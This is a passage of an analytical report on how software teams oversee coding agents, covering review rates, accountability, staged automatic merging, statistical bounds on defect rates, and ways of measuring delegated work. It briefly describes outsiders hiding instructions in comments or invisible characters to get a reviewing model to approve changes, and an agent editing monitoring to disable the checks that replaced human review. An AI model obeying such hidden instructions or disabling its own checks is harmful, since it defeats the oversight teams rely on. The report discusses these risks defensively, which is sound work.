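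The 82 percent may also be too high. Respondents were describing their organisations' practice, and a manager may count a two-minute glance as a review. Russo found that when projects with public repositories accepted an agent's pull request, they merged it within six minutes more than half the time. Companies may well be stricter than volunteer projects, and his data are from 2025, but the two results are hard to reconcile unless many of the reviews that respondents reported are very short.

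The 47 percent who rely on agents for review don't necessarily do without people. At least 29 percent of respondents must have given both answers, so in many organisations an agent probably reads the change first and a person reads it afterwards. Agent review also takes different forms. An agent that rereads its own work in the same session is likely to repeat its misunderstanding, though this is less of a danger with a separate copy that sees only the change, as in the Bun port. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst, told Kerner that he wouldn't let the agent that generated the code be "the final validator".

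When an AI tool flags something, 74 percent always or usually have a person verify it. This protects developers from false alarms but doesn't catch faults that the tool missed. In the shop, a reviewing agent might flag a clumsy comment in the renamed function but miss that the new name will make the accounting job fail that night. A developer who verified only the flagged comment would miss it too.

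People keep the merge decision partly because agents' code needs checking. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that AI-generated pull requests have 1.7 times the usual number of issues, and that the bugs are harder to spot because the code looks so polished. The polish is the bigger problem for human review, because experienced reviewers often find a colleague's mistakes by slowing down where the author seems unsure, and they can't do that when the code is uniformly neat.

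### Whether to release, and whether to roll back

The decision to release has usually stayed with people or with rules they wrote, but the evidence is thin. Most developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had no plans to use AI for deployment, but agents have since taken on more of this work. In Anthropic's sessions, the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14 percent in October 2025 to 21 percent in April 2026. However, an agent that runs the deployment commands hasn't necessarily made the decision to deploy.

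There is good reason for people to decide when to release a change even if an agent wrote it, because the timing depends on facts that are rarely in the repository, such as a sale that starts in the morning or the absence of the only person who understands the payment system. Google's developers released the changes to their two largest IDs slowly and watched for problems, although the model had done much of the editing.

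Rolling back is easier to automate because speed matters and the old version was working before the update. The shop could set a rule that restores the old version whenever more than 2 percent of payments fail within five minutes. A person still makes the decision in advance by choosing the threshold. This doesn't require a language model, and a fixed rule is easier to test.

The rule is dangerous if the new version has already converted the stored orders to a new format. The old version may be unable to read them, so restoring it could turn a partial failure into a complete one. A person should decide whether to roll back such changes, ideally using a plan made before the release. Rolling back the whole shop would also be excessive for the failed accounting job, which someone can fix by correcting one line in a settings file.

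### Who answers for an agent's change?

LeadDev also asked who is accountable for how a change behaves once customers use it, when one agent writes the change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. No answer had a majority. Of the respondents, 48 percent named the person who requested the change, 14 percent named the person who approved it, and the other 38 percent gave another answer or none.

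It makes sense to hold the requester accountable, because she is the only person in the scenario who certainly made a decision about this change, and she could have asked for a human review. Holding her accountable also reduces the problem in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, where a developer delegates too readily because other teams bear most of the loss. CodeRabbit does this with its own engineers. Gill told Kerner that most of its low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review, but the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must then have their changes reviewed until their record improves.

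The word "requester" is ambiguous, though. In the shop, a support employee might file the request, a developer might turn it into an instruction for the agent, and a third person might have written the rule that merges anything with passing tests. If that rule lets an edit to the payment code through, it would be unreasonable to blame the support employee, because the developer chose to delegate the task and the person who wrote the rule chose which changes could be merged without anyone reading them. Naming an owner for each automatic rule, as well as for each change, would make responsibility clearer.

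Accountability also depends on records. Only 22 percent of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, while 30 percent said theirs track how many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies usually charge) they use. Another 24 percent said theirs track no review metrics. A company that doesn't know which changes failed can hold someone responsible after a major accident, but it can't identify a developer or a merge rule that lets through a small fault every week.

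### How much can people read?

Every decision people keep takes some of their attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce at the company. By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

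These ratios compare time, not useful work. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, Anthropic assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the time that agents and their subagents (helpers an agent starts for part of a task) were running, leaving out waits of more than half an hour. Six subagents that search the same code for an hour count as six hours, even if five find nothing.

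Reading time bears more directly on human decisions. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. It also gives weekly figures by department.

| Department | Hours a week to read all agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
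| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a forty-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. That assumes 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose, and judging code takes longer. Nobody needs to read all of it, since it presumably includes notes on abandoned attempts and other things that no longer matter. The table doesn't show how much of the unread output was important, but it does show that oversight can't depend on people reading everything.

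Agents in these sessions spent 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little, and interrupting a developer can cost more, especially when agents can't tell which of their questions are urgent. One engineer at Anthropic complained that a request to open a juice box arrived with the same level of concern as one from somebody with a bleeding finger.

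Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. One such tool is an agent that sorts other agents' requests. It saves attention, but it also determines which decisions a person gets to make. If it classifies a question about the shop's settings file as trivial, the developer won't be asked and will give up that decision without meaning to.

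People at Anthropic also spend more time deciding things together. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who manage nobody spend 16 percent more. Some of this increase is due to the company's growth. In Anthropic's 2025 study, by contrast, some staff said that working with AI meant they collaborated less with colleagues. Hochstein relays the researchers' explanation that engineers now spend more time on strategic work, which takes more conversation.

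Anthropic is an unusual case. It makes the agents, pays cost price for them and has an interest in showing how much they do. Wilmers and colleagues warn that much of the rest of the economy can't copy its practices, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. A company with one agent per developer won't face 424 hours of reading, but it may have the same problem on a smaller scale.

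### Should people approve lines or goals?

People disagree about what human approval should involve when nobody can read everything. One view is that approval without understanding isn't a decision, because a reviewer who would approve any tidy change with passing tests adds delay and someone to blame, but no judgement. Inc. Russia reports a related warning from a professor at Drexel University. An AI system may work reliably for months, so the employee learns that checking it rarely changes the result, yet everyone still expects the employee to step in and take responsibility when it fails. Research on automation bias supports this concern, since people using automated systems sometimes overlook problems or follow a recommendation despite evidence against it.

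On this view, a team that can't keep up should make fewer or smaller changes until its reviewers can explain what they approve. This would go against the current trend, as 67 percent of LeadDev's respondents said that pull requests had grown. It would also preserve benefits of review that a faster process might lose. Teams use review to build shared context and a sense of ownership, as Osmani (2026) notes in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*. Junior developers also learn judgement partly by reading code and having others criticise theirs. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors.

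The reviewer needs to know enough to refuse a bad change, but doesn't need to be able to explain every line. If approval required complete understanding, hardly anyone could approve anything. The shop's developers install new versions of outside libraries whose code they have never read, and managers approve work they couldn't have done themselves.

The opposing view is that people should approve goals and tests, and leave checking individual lines of code to machines. LeadDev describes the developer's job as moving from line-by-line review to validating intent. Osmani wants each pull request to come with evidence that it works, including automated tests and manual verification, so that reviewers can concentrate on risk, intent and accountability.

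Suppose a customer of the shop buys three items at 0.99 each, with 25 percent tax. If the code rounds once at the end, the total is 3.71. If it rounds each item first, the total is 3.72. A reviewer could easily miss the difference in the code, because both versions look reasonable. But an accountant who knows no Python can approve or reject a test that reads "three items at 0.99, expected total 3.71" in seconds, and she may understand the decision better than a programmer who has read every line of the code.

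A test covers only what somebody thought to check. The same change might also write every customer's address to a log file that the whole company can read, and the test would still pass because the total would still be 3.71. The Bun port passed every test and still had regressions, and METR's maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed their tests. Agents also write many of the tests, so a person who approves the goal without reading them may be approving `assert total is not None`, which passes even if the total is wrong.

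Reading the lines might not always have done better. Some of Bun's regressions came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust, which would fool most readers. The second view therefore seems the better starting point for work whose results can be written down as examples, if a person chooses or checks them. It is much less convincing for access rights, personal data and anything else where the harm doesn't appear in the output. In those cases, someone who knows the system should still read the lines. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the right approach also depends on the team, since a solo developer without users has a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application.

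A team can test whether its reviewers are really deciding what gets merged. Meta plants faults in code to check whether its tests catch them. A manager could test human review the same way, by occasionally adding a known, harmless fault to a pull request and secretly blocking the merge. If reviewers approve nearly all of these pull requests, the team is in effect merging automatically after a delay, even if its policy describes the approval as a human decision.

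## When can a task type run without a person checking every change?

A team can stop reading every change of a given type when its past reviews show that serious defects are rare, and when it can notice and undo those that still get through. How rare they must be depends on how much harm a defect would do. For a routine refactor, ninety reviewed changes without a serious defect may be enough, but payment code could require nearly two thousand. The most detailed accounts of companies that have stopped reading every change come from firms that sell automated review or coding agents, so there is more reason to be cautious about the accounts' conclusions than about the methods they describe.

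### Four stages of delegation

A task type can move through four stages, and it can also move back.

| Stage | What happens | What justifies moving up | What should move it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent suggests a change and a person makes it | People use most suggestions with little alteration | |
| Full review | The agent writes the change and a person reviews every one before the merge | Many reviews in a row without a serious defect that the automatic checks had missed | Repairing the agent's work takes longer than doing it by hand |
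| Sampled review | Changes merge when the checks pass, and a person reviews a random share of them | The samples stay clean, the alarms have caught real or planted faults, and the team can undo changes quickly | A serious defect, more reverts than the agreed limit, or a new model |
| Alarms only | Changes merge, and a person looks only when an alarm goes off | | A serious defect that set off no alarm |

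Moving from proposal to full review takes little evidence because a person still reads every change. Moving to sampled review is a much bigger step because a defect can reach customers before anyone can stop it. If people read the sample after the merge, even defects in the sampled changes can reach customers first, and the review mainly measures how often the agent is wrong.

Few task types are suited to running without a person checking every change. If an agent breaks an online shop's checkout, payments fail and an alarm goes off within minutes. But no alarm goes off when an agent writes a false sentence in the manual or a test that checks nothing, so a team that relies on alarms for documentation or tests is effectively not checking them.

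### How many clean changes are enough?

Suppose a reviewer has checked n changes and found no serious defect. If a share d of all such changes is defective, and each change is independent of the others, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of d that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − d) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small d, ln(1 − d) ≈ −d, so d ≈ 3/n

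Here ln is the natural logarithm. A run of 300 clean changes supports the claim that the defect rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1 percent. After 20 clean changes, the defect rate could still be about 14 percent. If the reviewer finds one defect, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so it takes roughly 475 changes to support a claim of below 1 percent.

The more harm a defect would do, the lower the defect rate a team must show before it skips review. In the earlier calculation, R was the time to review a change and L the loss from an escaped defect, both in minutes. Skipping the review saves R minutes but loses, on average, the defect rate times L, so it is worthwhile when the rate is below R/L. Since n clean changes support a rate below 3/n, the team needs more than 3L/R of them. That threshold is 90 changes for the illustrative refactor, with ten minutes of review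 and a 300-minute loss, and 1,800 if the refactor touches payment code and the loss is 6,000 minutes. Changes where a single defect could close the business should stay in full review whatever their record, because an average loss is a poor guide to that risk.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer finds every serious defect. If reviewers find only half, 300 apparently clean changes support only the claim that the serious defect rate is below 2 percent. Reviewers may find far fewer than half. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, which asks for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about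 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

The testers judged single commands in an artificial project, which differs from reviewing a finished change to code they are responsible for. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Still, a team shouldn't assume that its own reviewers catch everything. It can estimate the share they catch by planting known faults.

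### How slowly a sample finds defects

Suppose the shop's agents make 50 changes a week and 2 percent are defective, which is one bad change a week. A person who reviews 10 percent of the changes reads five a week. Even if she never misses a defect, she waits ten weeks on average to find the first one, and by then about nine others have merged unnoticed. There is a 36 percent chance that she finds nothing in the first ten weeks, and a manager might take this as a sign that the agents are reliable.

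| Share reviewed | Reviews a week | Average wait for the first defect | Clean weeks to support "below 1%" | Clean weeks to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 week | 6 | 60 |
| 50% | 25 | 2 weeks | 12 | 120 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 weeks | 60 | 600 |

A team should therefore collect most of its evidence while it still reviews everything. At five reviews a week, it would need more than eleven years to support "below 0.1 percent". A small team that delegates four refactors a week may never have a long enough record for its riskier code. It can reasonably keep reviewing those changes, since four a week take little time.

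The team has to sample changes at random to estimate the defect rate. If reviewers pick changes that look interesting, the rate they find will apply only to those changes. They can review such changes as well, but they should count them separately.

### Automatic merging in practice

Teams merged some changes automatically long before they used coding agents. Most software depends on outside libraries that get regular updates. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate open a pull request for each update, and many teams let the smallest ones merge once the tests pass. By convention, a change from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 only fixes bugs, while a change from 2 to 3 may break code that uses the library, so a person reads the larger updates. But a publisher may break something by accident even in a small update, or an attacker may have taken over the publisher's account. Some teams wait a few days before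 they install a new version, so that others find any problems first.

Fixed rules can also handle some changes that people write. At WordPress VIP, which hosts large websites, a bot approves a pull request if its PHP changes affect only things like comments and spacing, or if its files contain no PHP or JavaScript, according to the company's *Auto approvals*. A rule like this is easy to predict, but it can't identify a safe refactor, because a refactor changes working code.

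*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a system for deciding which pull requests need a human reviewer. Vercel, a web hosting company, has a language model label each pull request in one large repository as low or high risk. Styling, documentation, tests, refactors and features that are still switched off count as low risk, while authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high. Whatever the label, a person must review any pull request that changes at least 100 files or touches certain protected ones.

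Vercel introduced the system in steps. At first the labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the labels were accurate enough. Then developers could see and dispute the labels. Low-risk changes began merging without a reviewer only after that. The company had decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate exceeded 5.1 percent (three times its usual level), if the rollback rate tripled, or if the team turned against it.

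During the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and Vercel reverted none of them. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.45 percent on the revert rate, and Vercel's more cautious formula gives 0.6 percent, both below the 1 percent the company treated as safe. Developers chose to have another 513 low-risk changes reviewed, and Vercel reverted two of those. This doesn't show that skipping review is safer, because if review made no difference, both reverts would still fall among the reviewed changes about one time in five. Developers may also have picked harder changes for review.

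A revert count misses many defects because developers don't revert faults they haven't noticed, and they often fix known ones with another change. If the shop's rename had broken the accounting job at Vercel, someone would probably have corrected the settings file, and the revert rate would have stayed at zero. The 5.1 percent limit was also loose, at 13 times the revert rate of the low-risk changes that people reviewed.

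The rename would probably have skipped review as well. Vercel's model looks for signs of risk in the changed lines and labels the change low risk if it finds none. The rename is a refactor of forty files, well under the limit of 100, and nothing in those files mentions the accounting job. The model does better when the danger is visible, labelling 92 percent of security changes as high risk. The other 8 percent could skip review unless a fixed rule stopped them.

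The headline figure of 58 percent is hard to reconcile with the trial. If 43 percent of low-risk changes still received a voluntary review, as Phamous and colleagues report, 57 percent skipped it, and the share of all changes that skipped it must have been lower. The headline figure may come from a later period or refer only to low-risk changes.

Perhaps the best argument for Vercel's policy is that the old reviews achieved little. Reviewers had approved more than half of all pull requests without a comment. Once they had fewer to read, they raised security concerns on 27.2 percent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 percent. Reviewing everything had apparently left them less attention for the changes that needed it. Even so, the only rollback in the trial that involved an incident followed a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

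When a model reads and approves changes, people also have a reason to deceive it. An outsider could hide an instruction to the model in a comment or in invisible characters. Vercel removes invisible characters and never automatically approves work from first-time contributors. It also gives the model no tools, so a successful attack could at worst get a change approved.

*How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes a stricter rule at Ona, which sells coding agents. An agent can approve a change only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't alter the formats programs use to exchange data, database migrations, infrastructure and build settings, login and permission logic, audit logs, or monitoring. Developers can't declare their own changes low-risk. The ban on monitoring changes is worth copying, because an agent that can edit monitoring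 can also disable the checks that replaced human review.

At Ona a person still clicks the merge button, but that person may be the change's author, so the click doesn't guarantee that anyone else has read the change. Stark reports that median approval time fell from almost three hours to under four minutes. He gives no figures for defects, reverts or failed releases, so his account shows that the policy reduces waiting but not that it is safe.

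CodeRabbit says most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but there is even less detail to support this claim. Kerner gives no number of changes, definition of low risk or defect rate. The company's rule for returning to human review applies to individual engineers with a poor record, so it could miss a problem with a task type. If twenty engineers each ship one faulty refactor, none of them stands out, even though the company should probably go back to reviewing refactors.

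Vendors now offer automatic approval as a setting. CodeRabbit lets customers describe what makes a change risky and set the highest level of risk at which its software may approve a change. Its example of low risk is a change only to documentation or tests. Another product, cubic, leaves automatic approval off by default and offers a shadow mode for trying a policy before it issues real approvals. A team could use such a mode to collect the evidence that the 3/n rule requires. While people still review every change, the team can count how many changes the software would have approved and in how many of those a reviewer found a serious defect.

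### Gradual release and error budgets

When fewer people read changes before the merge, the team needs to limit the damage from faults that get through. A gradual release does this by sending a new version to a few customers first. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day and sends 1 percent of them through the new version. If a fault makes every payment fail, the shop loses a few orders before an alarm goes off, instead of a whole day's sales.

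Rarer faults take longer to find. At 1 percent, the new version handles 100 of the shop's orders a day. If all 100 succeed, the 3/n rule supports only a failure rate below 3 percent. Supporting a rate below 0.1 percent requires 3,000 successful orders, which takes thirty days at 1 percent or three days at 10 percent. A sensible plan might start at 1 percent for an hour to catch severe faults, then spend several days at 10 percent. Neither step would protect the accounting job, which runs once a night regardless of how many customers have the new version.

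An error budget helps a team decide when to move a task type back to full review. The team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept, and slows down once it reaches that limit, a practice Google's reliability engineers made popular. If the shop wants 99.9 percent of its 300,000 monthly orders to succeed, it can tolerate 300 failures a month. It could reserve 50 of these for failures caused by agents' changes that nobody reviewed. After the fiftieth, that work goes back to full review until the team has found the cause. Agreeing on the number beforehand matters because people who are used to fast merges will be tempted to make excuses for each failure.

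An error budget works only if the team can trace failures to particular changes. During its trial, Vercel matched each rolled-back deployment to the pull request that had triggered it. The budget also counts only the failures someone chose to measure, so a leak of customers' addresses would not use up any of it.

A low number of alarms has a similar weakness. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic's monitor blocked 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. That percentage is not a defect rate, because it leaves out any defects the monitor missed or wasn't looking for.

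### When old evidence stops counting

The 3/n rule applies to future changes only if they resemble the past ones. A new model breaks this assumption because the team's record comes from the old model. The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the existing checks weren't written to catch. Stark reports that Ona treats a change of model as a material change to its approval policy, which the head of product design and engineering must agree to.

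A company that switches models every few months would spend much of the year in full review if it started again from zero each time, because 300 reviews take six weeks at 50 changes a week. A faster approach is to give the new model a hundred old tasks whose correct results the team already knows, and then review every real change for a week or two. A hundred correct results would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3 percent, but the test would reveal a model that is much worse at the work.

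The shop's record is also weaker evidence in a new repository, because it depends partly on tests that stop many bad changes before a reviewer sees them. If 300 clean refactors all came from the well-tested product catalogue, they do little to predict what will happen in the warehouse software, which has hardly any tests. Spotify's agent had a similar difficulty when it moved from standard data pipelines to unusual ones. Each repository should therefore have its own stage for each task type, at least until it has its own record.

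The kinds of tasks given a label can also change over time. When refactors merge without review, developers have a reason to call more things refactors. Ona reduces this temptation by barring people from classifying their own work. Stark says engineers there now write smaller pull requests, since large ones are more likely to need human review. This is mostly an improvement, but someone could split a risky change of 3,000 lines into four pieces that each stay under the limit. A team can watch for both problems by tracking the size of its unreviewed changes and the parts of the system they touch.

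Similar changes also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If an agent renames a function in 300 files from one instruction and opens a pull request for each file, one misunderstanding could affect all of them. The pull requests are closer to one observation than to 300, so counting them separately would make the rule's bound far too low.

### How people relax checking in practice

Individual developers also check less as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual action in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude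 starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it resembles moving from full review to alarms, except that the developer has to notice the problem. But interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. When Claude classified the reasons for them, 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the person had enough help to continue alone.

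The rise in automatic approval may also reflect which users kept using the agent. The study covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Some may have changed a default setting that asked for approval every time. A developer who approves every command automatically can still read the whole pull request before merging it, so these figures don't measure how many finished changes went unchecked.

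In requests made to Claude through Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Either way, people do not seem to give agents the most independence on the easiest work, as a staged approach would.

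The February figures are for an older version of Claude Code. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped 89 percent of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

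Users approved 97 percent of requests to run a command but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented. Many of the commands were surely harmless, so the two rates don't directly measure how carefully users reviewed them. But they do suggest that a developer with ten minutes to supervise an agent should spend them reviewing its plan.

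## How is the share of delegated work measured?

The delegation share depends on the unit counted, so a company can accurately report very different figures for the same month's work. For example, a hypothetical team finishes 100 tasks in a month. Forty are small, and each would take a developer one hour by hand and needs 50 lines of code. The other 60 are large, and each would take six hours by hand and needs 300 lines. Agents complete 30 of the small tasks alone. In 50 of the large tasks, a developer directs an agent step by step, and the agent writes 90 percent of the lines. The developers do the remaining 20 tasks without AI.

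| What the team counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI touched | 30 + 50 of 100 tasks | 80% |
| Code that AI wrote | 1,500 + 13,500 of 20,000 lines | 75% |
| Tasks that agents completed alone | 30 of 100 tasks | 30% |
| The same tasks, in hours of work by hand | 30 of 400 hours | 7.5% |

Only the last two rows measure delegation, and they differ by a factor of four because the agents took only short tasks. Many teams start by delegating only short tasks, so counting tasks will often overstate the share of work delegated.

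Suppose that next month the developers stop directing agents on ten of the large tasks and let the agents finish them alone. The delegated share of hours triples from 7.5 to 22.5 percent, but the share of code written by agents rises only from 75 to 76.5 percent, because agents were already writing most of the code for those tasks. If the developers instead delegate the ten small tasks they had been doing by hand, the share of code rises to 77.5 percent, while the delegated share of hours reaches only 10 percent. Either way, the team has delegated 40 percent of its tasks. A manager who tracked only the share of code would think the second change was bigger.

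Published figures vary in the same way. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports a share of code, while other figures come from surveys or ratings of work records.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | April 2026 | New code at Google that AI generated (Semafor) | Google |
| Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into Anthropic's code that the company attributes to Claude (Anthropic) | Anthropic's software |
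| About 47% | May to July 2026 | Code that agents fully generated, averaged over developers (JetBrains) | The developers, from memory |
| 26% | August 2026 | Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4, where AI leads and a person supervises (Mint) | Largely Claude, from work records |
| "0–20%" | August 2025 | Work that Anthropic's staff said they could fully delegate (Anthropic) | The staff, by estimate |

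### Shares of code

Google's figure was 25 percent in 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He also said that engineers had moved from prompting an AI to supervising teams of agents. The three percentages therefore cover at least two kinds of work and can't show when delegation began or how far it has gone.

Semafor doesn't say whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, and the share depends on which it counts. In Google's migration of ID numbers, for example, the model's share of edited characters was nearly twice the share of changes that contained only its edits.

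Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic adds that its leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which nobody intends to keep, while the 80 percent figure covers only lines merged to production.

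Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its software fails to recognise some of Claude's lines, and because the remainder includes code generated automatically by other programs rather than typed by people. If, out of every 1,000 merged lines, Claude wrote 800, ordinary programs generated 100 and people typed 100, Claude's share would be 80 percent of all the lines but 89 percent of those written by either Claude or a person. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know which one a company is reporting. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, uses the leaders' estimate, though the company's measurement supports only "over 80 percent".

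A rising share of code written by agents doesn't prove that people write less, because agents may be adding to existing work rather than taking it over. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that larger total came from people, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as many lines as before, and Claude's 80 percent would all be additional code. The actual number of handwritten lines is probably much lower, since part of that fifth is automatic and one employee reported writing no code for about five months.

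### What developers report

JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers to estimate what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the previous month was fully generated by agents, written with some AI assistance, or written without any. The averages were about 47, 38 and 27 percent, which add up to 112 percent.

Part of the excess comes from how JetBrains recorded the answers. For each category, developers picked a band, such as 1–20 or 81–99 percent, and JetBrains counted everyone in a band at its midpoint. A developer whose true split was 96, 2 and 2 percent would count as 90, 10.5 and 10.5, for a total of 111. Some developers also gave inconsistent answers, and JetBrains removed only the worst of these. It would have kept someone who claimed that agents had fully generated at least 81 percent of their code and that they themselves had written at least 61 percent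 with assistance.

JetBrains also sorted the developers into three groups by their answers, and the totals differ between the groups.

| Group | Share of developers | Fully by agents | With AI assistance | Without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% | 105% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 120% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% | 110% |

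The excess is largest in the middle group, which mixes the two ways of using AI. Some of these developers may have counted the same code twice, because "fully generated" code is hard to separate from "assisted" code. The invented team would have the same difficulty. Its agents wrote 7.5 percent of the code in delegated tasks and another 67.5 percent under step-by-step direction. The developers would answer 7.5 percent if they understood "fully generated by AI agents" to mean work they hadn't steered, but 75 percent if they took it to mean lines they hadn't typed.

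The 47 percent figure is therefore uncertain even as a summary of what people believe. Scaling all three averages down so that they add up to 100 percent would lower it to 42 percent, and subtracting the whole excess from the agents' share would lower it to 35 percent.

JetBrains' average counts every developer's percentage equally, apart from adjustments to make the sample resemble the world's developers, so it also isn't a share of all code. Suppose agents write 90 percent of one developer's 1,000 lines a week and 10 percent of a colleague's 200. The average of the two percentages is 50, but agents wrote 77 percent of the code. Heavy users of agents probably produce more lines, which could explain some of the gap between JetBrains' average and the figures from Google and Anthropic. Those companies also build AI and adopted it early.

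The share varies widely around the average. Only about 22 percent of developers said that agents generated more than 80 percent of their code. This group made up 32 to 35 percent of developers in China, Japan and South Korea but around 16 percent in Europe and the United Kingdom. One in five developers wrote no code without some help from AI. Programmers who mainly use C or C++ still wrote 38 percent of their code by hand. The worldwide average would therefore be a poor benchmark for a bank in Frankfurt with an old C++ system.

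The JetBrains result can also be reconciled with the Stack Overflow survey, in which 63 percent of respondents rarely or never let agents complete tasks on their own, because JetBrains asked about code and Stack Overflow asked about tasks. A developer who directs agents through every task could truthfully report both that they generate most of her code and that they never finish a task alone.

Usage records don't rely on people's memory, but researchers still have to decide what to count. In its 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic compared Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21. A model also rated the later tasks as harder, at 3.8 on a five-point scale, up from 3.2. This is reasonable evidence that people were steering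 less, but one task can span several transcripts. If a developer gets a poor result, closes the session and starts again with a better instruction, the records contain two sessions with little steering, even though she has spent the morning on one change.

The product people use also affects how much they steer. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code with the company's chat product and Cowork, its agent for general office work. For similar requests for a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. A company that moved its staff from chat or Cowork to Claude Code might therefore see its measured delegation rise even if their work stayed the same.

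### Rating the work itself

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring delegation because it rates how people and AI divided the work. According to Mint, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and classified the work using Epoch AI's levels. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, with nothing at AL5.

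The more than 90 percent of work at AL3 or above includes the 26 percent, so a person still directed the AI closely in roughly two-thirds of the work. The headlines suggest more autonomy than this. In Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, "drives" suggests that the AI chose the direction, but AL4 still involves a prompt and human supervision.

Any measure with fixed levels can also jump when the work changes only slightly. To simplify, suppose AL4 meant that the agent did more than half of a task. If the agent's part grew from 45 to 55 percent in 26 of 100 tasks and stayed the same in the others, the share of tasks at AL4 would rise from 0 to 26 percent, even though the agent's part of all the work grew by only 2.6 percentage points. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's case was this extreme, and the change since February may well be large. But the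 speed of the change would be much easier to judge if the index also showed how many tasks were close to the boundary.

Neither Mint nor Ghaffary explains whether Anthropic's index gives a two-week experiment more weight than a ten-minute fix. If all tasks count equally, Claude could lead 26 percent of them and still account for a much smaller share of the effort. The invented team roughly resembles the index, with AI involved in 80 percent of its tasks and leading 30 percent, but the delegated tasks account for 7.5 percent of the hours.

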